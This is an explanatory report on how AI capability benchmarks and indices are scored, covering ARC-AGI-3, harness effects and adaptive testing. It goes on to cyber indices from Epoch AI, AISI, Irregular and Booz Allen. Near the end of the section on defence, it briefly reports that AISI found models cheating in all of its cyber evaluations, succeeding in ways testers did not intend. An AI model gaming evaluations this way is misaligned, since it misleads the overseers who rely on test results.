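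Two models' scores on the same benchmark can cover different tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Suppose Fable scored 50% on its 113 tasks. Astra's lead across all 122 would then have been between just under 2 points, if Fable had earned full marks on the other nine, and about 9 points, if it had scored zero on them.

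### ARC-AGI-3 leaves the floor

Models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 at first, but their scores became informative within months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, released it in March 2026. It consists of small, unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The designers tested every game on ten members of the public and kept only those that people found easy.

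*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a model by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number a skilled human tester needs. If the human needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 100, the model's efficiency is 0.1, which the benchmark squares to give a level score of 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

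These rules give partial credit, but weak performance still scores close to zero. A model that finishes only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as the human baseline, scores about 0.4%. Noqta reports that the best score at launch was 0.37%. The table shows that score and later ones under the Foundation's standard conditions.

| Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
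| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | −5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1.5 |

From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by only 1.3 points, but its log-odds rose by 2.1, almost as much as the 2.3 increase that came with the 51-point rise from Opus 5 to Fable 5.2. The early gains may therefore have been large, but scores that low are too imprecise to be sure.

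Published ECI values allow a rough check of how well early results would have placed ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.7, with an ECI of 155.9, scored 0.18%. If the slope is the same as for the first ARC-AGI, 0.21, that score implies a difficulty of 186. At 14 points a year, the best models would have needed about two years to reach that level. But GPT-5.6 Sol, with an ECI of 162, scored 7.8%, and Astra, at 166, scored 62.7%. Those two results imply a difficulty of about 165 and a slope of about 0.7. The early estimate would have been about 20 points too high, mostly because it assumed the wrong slope.

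The slope of 0.7 is uncertain because the two models are only four points apart, but there are reasons to expect a steep slope. Squaring the efficiency lowers the scores of models that play inefficiently, and models seem to improve abruptly once they work out a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern, in which frontier models that understand a game's mechanics generally play about as efficiently as people.

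Scores near zero can also have causes other than a lack of capability. One is the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built by hand. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the special harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticises the official harness for discarding a model's private reasoning after every move and deleting the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on non-public games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness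 and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing a long history.

That gap is 6.4 in log-odds, almost as large as the difference between Opus 4.7 and Astra on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. An index that used each model's best score could mix harnesses in the same way. Treating the two harnesses as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, would avoid this.

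ARC Prize now publishes both results. It considers the Standard harness better for comparing companies' models, while the other result shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Results with developers' tools have already lost most of their value for ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with these tools and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, compared with 70.3% and 49.8% on the Standard harness.

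When scores are still near zero, examining failed attempts can reveal more than the scores do. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' written reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked. Such findings can't determine a benchmark's difficulty, but they can help distinguish a model that is close to succeeding from one that isn't.

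### Placing a task at a chosen success rate

For many purposes, the 50% score that defines a benchmark's difficulty isn't good enough. Solving the capability equation for C gives the level a model needs for any other success rate p:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

A benchmark's place on the scale depends on its slope as well as its difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ, so they are in the same place only at a score of 50%.

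| Expected score | ECI needed on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ECI needed on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 139 |
| 50% | 145 | 145 |
| 80% | 163 | 152 |
| 95% | 182 | 159 |

WeirdML is the easier of the two benchmarks at a target success rate of 20% but much the harder at 80%, so which one is harder depends on the success rate chosen.

School testers face the same choice when they show the public what a test score means. NAEP, the national assessment of American pupils, places a written-answer question at the score where a pupil has a 65% chance of getting it right. For multiple-choice questions with four options, it uses 74% to allow for guessing, since a pupil who knows the answer 65% of the time and guesses otherwise will be right about 74% of the time. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, uses 62%. Choosing a higher percentage would move every question up the scale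 without any change in the questions or the pupils.

A success rate of 50% gives the most reliable position, because errors in the slope don't affect it. If WeirdML's slope were really 0.10 instead of 0.08, the 80% point would fall from 163 to 159, while the 50% point would not move. But a company that wants to give a job to a model needs to know when the model will usually succeed, so it may have to use the less certain 80% point.

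The same formula works for a single task, with p as the chance that one attempt succeeds, but a single task provides much less data. If a model succeeds in four of eight attempts, its true success rate could be from 16% to 84%. With a slope of 0.21, the task's difficulty is then uncertain by 8 points in either direction. Results from ten such models would reduce the uncertainty to between 2 and 3 points, if the task doesn't suit some of them unusually well.

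### Tasks that no model has solved

If no model has solved a task, its difficulty has to come from something other than models' scores. One candidate is the time a skilled person needs. Ho and colleagues' formula for time horizons can be turned round to give the capability at which a model should succeed half the time on a task that takes a person t minutes:

C = (ln t + 4.58) / 3.69

A 40-hour task has a C of 3.35, or about 167 on the ECI scale by the rough conversion used earlier. If one statistician's prediction of a longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 is right, the same task would be about six points lower.

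Estimating difficulty from human time can go badly wrong outside the kind of work that METR timed, which was mostly software. ARC-AGI-3's designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. The formula puts a 20-minute task at an ECI of about 136, roughly the level of GPT-4.5, but the benchmark's scores put its difficulty at about 165. Even within software, tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty, so human time is better for placing a large group of similar tasks than a single task.

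Experts can also rate a task's difficulty, taking into account things that completion time doesn't measure, such as whether a problem needs a new idea. But they have often misjudged how hard tasks would be for models, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath Tier 4. Before ARC-AGI-3's launch, ARC Prize expected that models would need many more actions than people even when they could finish a game. Astra, with OpenAI's history features, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

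Experts may be good at ranking tasks by difficulty even if they can't predict when models will solve them. An analyst could test this by asking them to rate a mixture of unsolved tasks and tasks whose difficulty the fit has already estimated. If their ratings match the fitted difficulties, their ratings of the unsolved tasks deserve some weight.

A rubric makes such judgements more systematic. Raters score how much each task demands of several abilities, such as background knowledge or long chains of reasoning, and a statistical model is fitted to solved tasks to estimate how those demands affect success. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier studies that used rubrics to analyse what models can do. The method has to extrapolate to unsolved tasks. For example, if no solved task needs more than ten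 steps of reasoning, there are no data on how much harder a task with a hundred steps would be.

All three methods are most useful for setting a prior on difficulty, which can be corrected after the first real successes. Estimates from these methods should count less than scores.

### Choosing the most informative questions

Once a set of questions has known difficulties, a tester doesn't need to ask a new model all of them. A question's information about a model's capability is proportional to

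α²p(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. As with whole benchmarks, this is highest at 50%. An adaptive test therefore starts with a rough guess at the model's capability, asks the most informative question, updates the guess and repeats.

Krumdick and colleagues tested this with answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions, which covered 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. They used 55 of the models to estimate the properties of the questions and tested the method on the other 10, repeating this with 20 random splits. They gave each model a general ability and three more specific ones instead of a single capability, and chose each question to reduce uncertainty about the model's performance on other tasks. After 16 questions, the method predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks the model hadn't yet taken with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions,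 the error was below 6 points.

Questions also differ widely in cost, because some require a model to read and write much more text than others. For GPT-4o, an average question about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. Weighing each question's information against its expected cost reduced the text needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

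This is impressive, but it makes new models easier to place, not new benchmarks. The 112 tasks were new only to the model under test, since the other 55 models had already answered every question. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too. A model stronger than any before it may find no question in the bank that it would get right only half the time. The hardest questions, which no earlier model has answered correctly, have no reliable difficulty estimate.

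The same mathematics can help a tester choose which models to run on a new benchmark. If the scores contain only chance errors, two groups of models give the best estimates of difficulty and slope when one is expected to score about 18% and the other about 82%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the two groups would be about 15 ECI points apart, which is roughly a year of progress at the frontier. On one as shallow as WeirdML, they would be almost 40 points apart, so the tester would need to include models nearly three years older than the leading ones.

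## Indices for cyber capability and other single domains

A general index averages out the differences between fields, so Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, it adds no new tests. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their scores on that field's benchmarks.

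Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 160 and slopes of 0.2. A model with a general ECI of 155 should score 73% on the first and 27% on the second. If it scores 88% and 50% instead, both results imply a capability of 160, which becomes its mathematics ECI. The model does mathematics as well as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but it is weaker in other domains.

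When the difficulties and slopes are fixed, each score gives an estimate of capability by itself, so an index can use very few tests. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field, compared with four for the general index.

The error bars are based on about 1,000 draws from the general index's Bayesian fit, each with its own difficulties and slopes. For each draw, the method resamples a model's scores ten times with replacement and refits the capability to each sample. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting 10,000 estimates.

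This can mislead when a model has only two scores. In the example, both scores imply 160, so resampling them adds no spread, and the interval reflects only the uncertainty about the benchmarks, even though the two scores may have agreed by luck. If they had implied 150 and 170, a quarter of the samples would contain only the first score and another quarter only the second, so the interval would cover at least 150 to 170.

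The domain indices also anchor Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so they can't show whether either model is unusually good or bad in a field. Instead, the other models' values shift. If GPT-5's mathematics scores alone implied 153, resetting it to 150 would lower a model at 160 to about 156.

### Why progress looks equally fast in every field

Epoch AI warns that its domain indices can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering over the long run, because the method scales them all to rise at the general index's overall pace.

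Most of this happens in the general fit, before the domain refit. Suppose the best models gain 10 points on the general index while their log-odds rise by 4 on mathematics tests and by 2 on software tests. The general fit then gives the mathematics tests a slope of 0.4 and the software tests a slope of 0.2. The domain refit divides each gain by its slope and gets 10 points in both fields. The slopes have absorbed the faster progress in mathematics, so the domain indices don't show it. Readers can't infer it from the slopes either, because a benchmark also has a steep slope when its tasks are all about equally hard.

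The indices can still show a sudden jump in one field, or a family of models that moves from below its expected level to above it. Epoch AI used its cyber index to look for such a jump.

### A separate fit for cyber

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI cannot take the difficulties and slopes for a cyber index from it and has to estimate them first. It runs the older least-squares fit on the general and cyber benchmarks together, which places the cyber benchmarks on the general scale through models evaluated on both kinds. It then holds the cyber benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and refits the models' capabilities on those benchmarks alone, as it does for mathematics.

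In June 2026, Epoch AI described the index as using about fifteen benchmarks. By November, it counted 34 more in its documentation. Part of the increase may come from counting differently, because the June list has 15 headings but at least 20 separate sets of scores. One heading covers four difficulty levels that Epoch AI treats as four benchmarks.

Comparisons between the cyber and general indices are less exact because the two are fitted separately. Epoch AI takes the general values it shows beside the cyber ones from the published Bayesian fit, not the joint fit, and the cyber index may lag behind updates to the general one. A difference of a point or two between a model's cyber and general values could therefore come from the method. Some models, such as the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber value but too few other results for a general one.

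### Seven months ahead of trend

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's index supported Anthropic's claim on exploitation. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend through the best models since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

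Months ahead of trend is a better measure here than points. It is a model's lead in points divided by the trend's points per month, so rescaling the index to match the general pace doesn't change it. But it depends on the trend being straight, and the trend covers little more than a year.

The intervals for the two models' leads overlap between 3 and 5 months, but this overlap can't be used to judge which model is better, because an error in the trend line would move both leads together. There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, since even the low end of its interval is 3 months, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead it was.

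Many of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 couldn't have shown a large gap. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem with its own tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

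Two newer benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, had more room for higher scores, and Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on both. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to these two tests, along with AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark, SCONE-Bench.

There were also two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early checkpoint, saved before the model was finished, and Anthropic gave a much stronger version to selected organisations in April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who called the two models equal were right about the version they had seen. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's comparison as a match. The cyber index lists the two versions separately. Merging them under one name and keeping the best score on each benchmark would have mixed results from a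 weaker and a stronger model.

### Steps or completed attacks

AISI's cyber ranges show how much the scoring rule matters. A range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a long sequence of steps without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. AISI published the first results for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and later tested a newer checkpoint.

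| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | shown only in a chart | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | shown only in a chart | 3 of 10 |

The earlier checkpoint had as many full completions as GPT-5.5, and the newer one had twice as many. But with ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

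Epoch AI instead uses the average share of steps completed. On this measure, Opus 4.6 scores 50% and the earlier checkpoint 69%, a gap of 0.8 in log-odds. If only full completions counted, Opus 4.6 would score zero, and its distance from Mythos Preview would have no upper limit.

Counting steps treats them all as equal, although some are much harder than others. The steps also come in sequence, so if a model gets stuck early, its score doesn't show whether it could have done the later ones. On Cooling Tower, for example, the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems.

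A tester could also score progress by larger stages. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and counts those. A model that stops just short of a milestone gets no credit for the steps since the last one, so the same run can get a different percentage than it would if steps were counted.

The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the Cooling Tower range, but Epoch AI left the result out under its rule because AISI published no average number of steps for it. The average must have been at least 30%, since the three completed runs alone account for that much, and a fit that accepted lower bounds could have used this figure. Instead, the index includes earlier models' step scores on Cooling Tower but not the result of the only model that had completed it, which probably understates Mythos Preview's lead.

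The index isn't consistent about full and partial credit. CyScenarioBench, a similar test from the security lab Irregular, counts only fully completed runs. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, but Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none, so the test can't separate those two. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that the results from different companies were comparable.

### One attempt or sixteen

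The cyber benchmarks also differ in how many attempts a model gets.

| Benchmark | What counts as a success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking puzzles | Solving a puzzle | 1 |
| CVE-Bench, as run by OpenAI | Breaking into one of 34 web applications | 1 |
| SCONE-Bench | Exploiting a contract | Any of 8 |
| OpenAI's competition puzzles | Solving a puzzle | Any of 12 |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | Completing a range | Any of 16 |

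If a model succeeds with probability p each time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time scores 57% with 8 attempts and 81% with 16. One that succeeds half the time scores 99.6% with 8. Extra attempts therefore lift weak models out of the uninformative range near zero but push strong ones towards the ceiling.

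Extra attempts also widen the measured gap between models. If two models solve 10% and 50% of tasks with one attempt per task, the gap between them in log-odds is 2.2, and it grows to 5.3 with eight attempts. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because this calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If every model gets the same number of attempts, the fit can largely correct for the effect by giving the benchmark a lower difficulty and a steeper slope.

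An attacker who can easily try again needs only one success, so the 16-attempt figure may be closer to the real danger. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the one-attempt figure is more relevant.

Another drawback of OpenAI's ranges is that there are only 15, each scored pass or fail, so one more success raises the score by almost 7 points.

OpenAI also changed the set-up for its competition puzzles. It tested o3 and earlier models on the original version, and GPT-5 and later models on a revised one. Epoch AI treats the two versions as separate benchmarks, which is safer than assuming the scores are comparable. But no model has scores on both, so the versions can be linked only through models' scores on other tests.

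### How much text a model may use

Testers also have to limit the tokens a model can use. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may show only that the model ran out of tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

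A low token limit also shrinks the differences between models. Earlier models often got stuck and gained little from more tokens, but UK AISI and Irregular found that recent ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many. Giving every model the same low limit is fair in one sense, but it hides much of what the newest models can do.

For AISI's ranges, Epoch AI uses only runs with a limit of 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had stopped improving well before its limit of 10 million. Even 100 million tokens isn't enough to show Mythos Preview's best performance, since its average was still rising when the runs ended. Long runs are also expensive, so AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 up to 100 million.

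AISI's puzzles use different limits, which in its April charts were 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the two easier levels and 50 million for the two harder ones. Epoch AI treats each level as a separate benchmark, which makes this difference matter less, because a generous limit that applies to every model just makes that benchmark easier.

### Scores read off charts

Epoch AI had to read many of the scores off published charts, including AISI's puzzle results, the later results on The Last Ones and most SCONE-Bench results. A one-point misreading hardly matters in the middle of the range but matters more near the ceiling.

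Missing details are a bigger concern than misread charts. The security company XBOW published results for six models on its private web-hacking benchmark, but Epoch AI could not confirm anything further about how XBOW obtained them.

On ExploitBench, Epoch AI had full records for most models. For each flaw, it used the better result from two settings, one with extra prompts to keep the model working and one without. For the April version of Mythos Preview, it had only the averages on the benchmark's website. If those averages came from a single setting, the other models had a slight advantage, so this difference in scoring can't explain Mythos Preview's lead.

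### Finding flaws is a different skill

An attacker has to find a weakness before exploiting it, but the index mostly measures exploitation. ExploitGym, ExploitBench and CyberGym all give the model information about the flaw. A few tests involve some searching. SCONE-Bench gives the model only a contract's code, and OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench provides neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. But in June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark that tested whether a model could find flaws in source code. If a new model were much better at finding flaws in source code but no better at anything else, its value on the cyber index would hardly change.

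Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence outside benchmarks. It counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of the model to find flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding.

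A test on curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, gave a similar result. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did much better than the earlier tools. But curl is a single project that had already been searched thoroughly, so this doesn't show that the model would add little elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that there was a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but that it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved, if at all.

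The index also barely covers defence. Only one of the June benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, tests defensive work, by having models write rules that detect attacks. AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected network.

Some scores may also include successes achieved in ways the testers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

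### Is cyber skill one ability?

Using a single value for cyber capability assumes that models' cyber skills rise together, just as the general index assumes that all capabilities do. AISI found a modest exception in its comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On separate, well-defined tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but fell behind the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

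Both open models therefore did relatively worse on long attacks. AISI couldn't tell whether they lacked a specific cyber skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also gave the ranges less weight because there were so few of them. Still, a cyber index built mainly from short tasks would make these models look closer to the frontier than one built mainly from ranges.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

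AISI measures progress on its separate tasks with time horizons, as METR does for software, and focuses on a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend.

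The scale has no maximum, but the longest task used to measure it takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. When models solve nearly all of these, they fail too rarely to show the task length at which their success rate would drop to 80%.

AISI made its tests harder by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It says that without this limit, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. The limit also lets AISI compare old and new models under the same conditions, but the resulting horizons are for models working with a small token budget.

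In its later study, AISI estimated that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is longer than AISI's longest task, which AISI described in May as taking 12 hours. AISI used a fit with a penalty, which keeps the estimate finite even when a model rarely fails. In that case the penalty may largely determine the estimate, as it may for perfect scores on a capability index.

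An advantage of time horizons is that AISI can place a new task on the scale before any model has solved it, because the difficulty comes from how long an expert needs. A fitted index can't do this, since scores of zero set only a lower limit on difficulty. But AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Adding tasks also changes the test, so AISI uses a fixed subset of 70 of its 96 tasks for historical comparisons. Only eight of those 70 are at the expert level, so the subset has few tasks that are hard for the newest models.

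### A scale built from individual tasks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method closer to Epoch AI's, also inspired by item response theory. CAISI estimates capability from whether models solve individual tasks, and sets the unit so that a 200-point gain triples a model's odds of solving a given task. This scale is close to the Elo system in chess, where a 200-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 3.2.

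Raising a model's success rate on a task from 20% to 80% multiplies its odds of success by 16, which takes about 500 points on this scale. If this holds for every task, all tasks have the same slope, whereas Epoch AI estimates a different slope for each benchmark. A shared slope means fewer parameters to estimate, but it will fit poorly if some tasks separate strong and weak models much more sharply than others.

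A scale of this kind doesn't require every model to take the same tests. When CAISI and UK AISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they could run only some of their cyber evaluations because of how the model was hosted, but they could still place it on such a scale. The scale has no maximum, but if a model solved every task, evaluators could give only a lower limit for its score. They can add new tasks once models already on the scale have tried them and at least some have succeeded.

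### FrontierCyber: real systems that change

Irregular responded to saturation with FrontierCyber, released in June 2026. It tests models on real phones, databases and other software, with their normal protections in place and no planted flaws. Irregular sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and hides a secret value that a model can obtain only by reaching that goal.

Irregular's challenges cover finding flaws as well as exploiting them, unlike most of the tests in Epoch AI's index. Nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or whether anyone can solve it, so Irregular first predicts its difficulty from features such as the programming language, how thoroughly experts have checked the software, and the strength of its defences. It sorts the challenges into four bands, from easy to elite. After models have tried the challenges, Irregular uses the results to correct its predictions.

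Models also get credit for partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without reaching the goal. Programs check full solutions, and experts help judge partial ones. Irregular warns that any single prediction may be wrong, so it bases conclusions on many challenges together.

FrontierCyber has no stated ceiling. A perfect score may be impossible because some systems may contain no usable flaw. Irregular can't estimate how many challenges are solvable by starting from a list of known flaws, as was possible for ExploitGym. Irregular can keep adding harder challenges, so the benchmark as a whole should take longer to saturate.

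The difficulty of a challenge also changes over time. A software update may remove a flaw, or someone may publish details that make it easy to exploit. Irregular therefore saves the exact set-up of each evaluation as a snapshot, but results from different months still aren't comparable. If it tests one model in June and another in September on the same snapshot, the later model may benefit from information published in between.

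This would distort an index like Epoch AI's, which gives each benchmark one fixed difficulty. If published information made a set of challenges 3.5 ECI points easier over three months, a new model no more skilled than the old one would appear to have made three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. To avoid this, an analyst would have to treat each round of testing as a new benchmark and run several models of known capability in every round to link the rounds.

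### Booz Allen's average of two scores

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services to government and business, publishes a much simpler measure. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* is the average of two scores:

Cyber Weapon Index = (Vulnerability Research Score + Kill Chain Attainment Score) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing its source code. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far the model gets through a simulated network attack, starting both with and without login details. Booz Allen repeats each test and checks the results against network traffic and security logs instead of relying on the model's own report.

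Scoring discovery separately from attack is useful because Epoch AI's cyber index can barely measure discovery. But averaging the two scores loses this distinction. A model that scores 80 at finding flaws and 20 at using them gets the same index value as one that scores 20 and 80.

Refusals make the index harder to interpret. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks without special permission from their developers, and Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk. If a refusal counts as zero, a model with a research score of 60 gets an index value of 30, however capable it would be without its safeguards. The index may then fairly measure what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but not the model's capability.

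The attack half of the index may already be close to its ceiling. In the October 2026 update, which expanded the index from 18 models to 30, Claude Opus 5 ranked first and gained full control of the test network in every attempt. Yet the highest attack score for any American model was 86. Booz Allen's description doesn't cover what the other 14 points require, so outsiders can't tell how much higher a better model could score.

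The company has an interest in showing that AI attacks are a serious threat, and the name of the index reflects that. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests from the published description. The ranking is better evidence of which models one experienced tester found most capable than of how much the models differ in capability.

Adding a model to the index doesn't change the other models' values, though it can in a fitted index. Adding or replacing a test would change them, as it would in the Artificial Analysis index, so Booz Allen would have to retest the older models to keep them comparable with the new ones.
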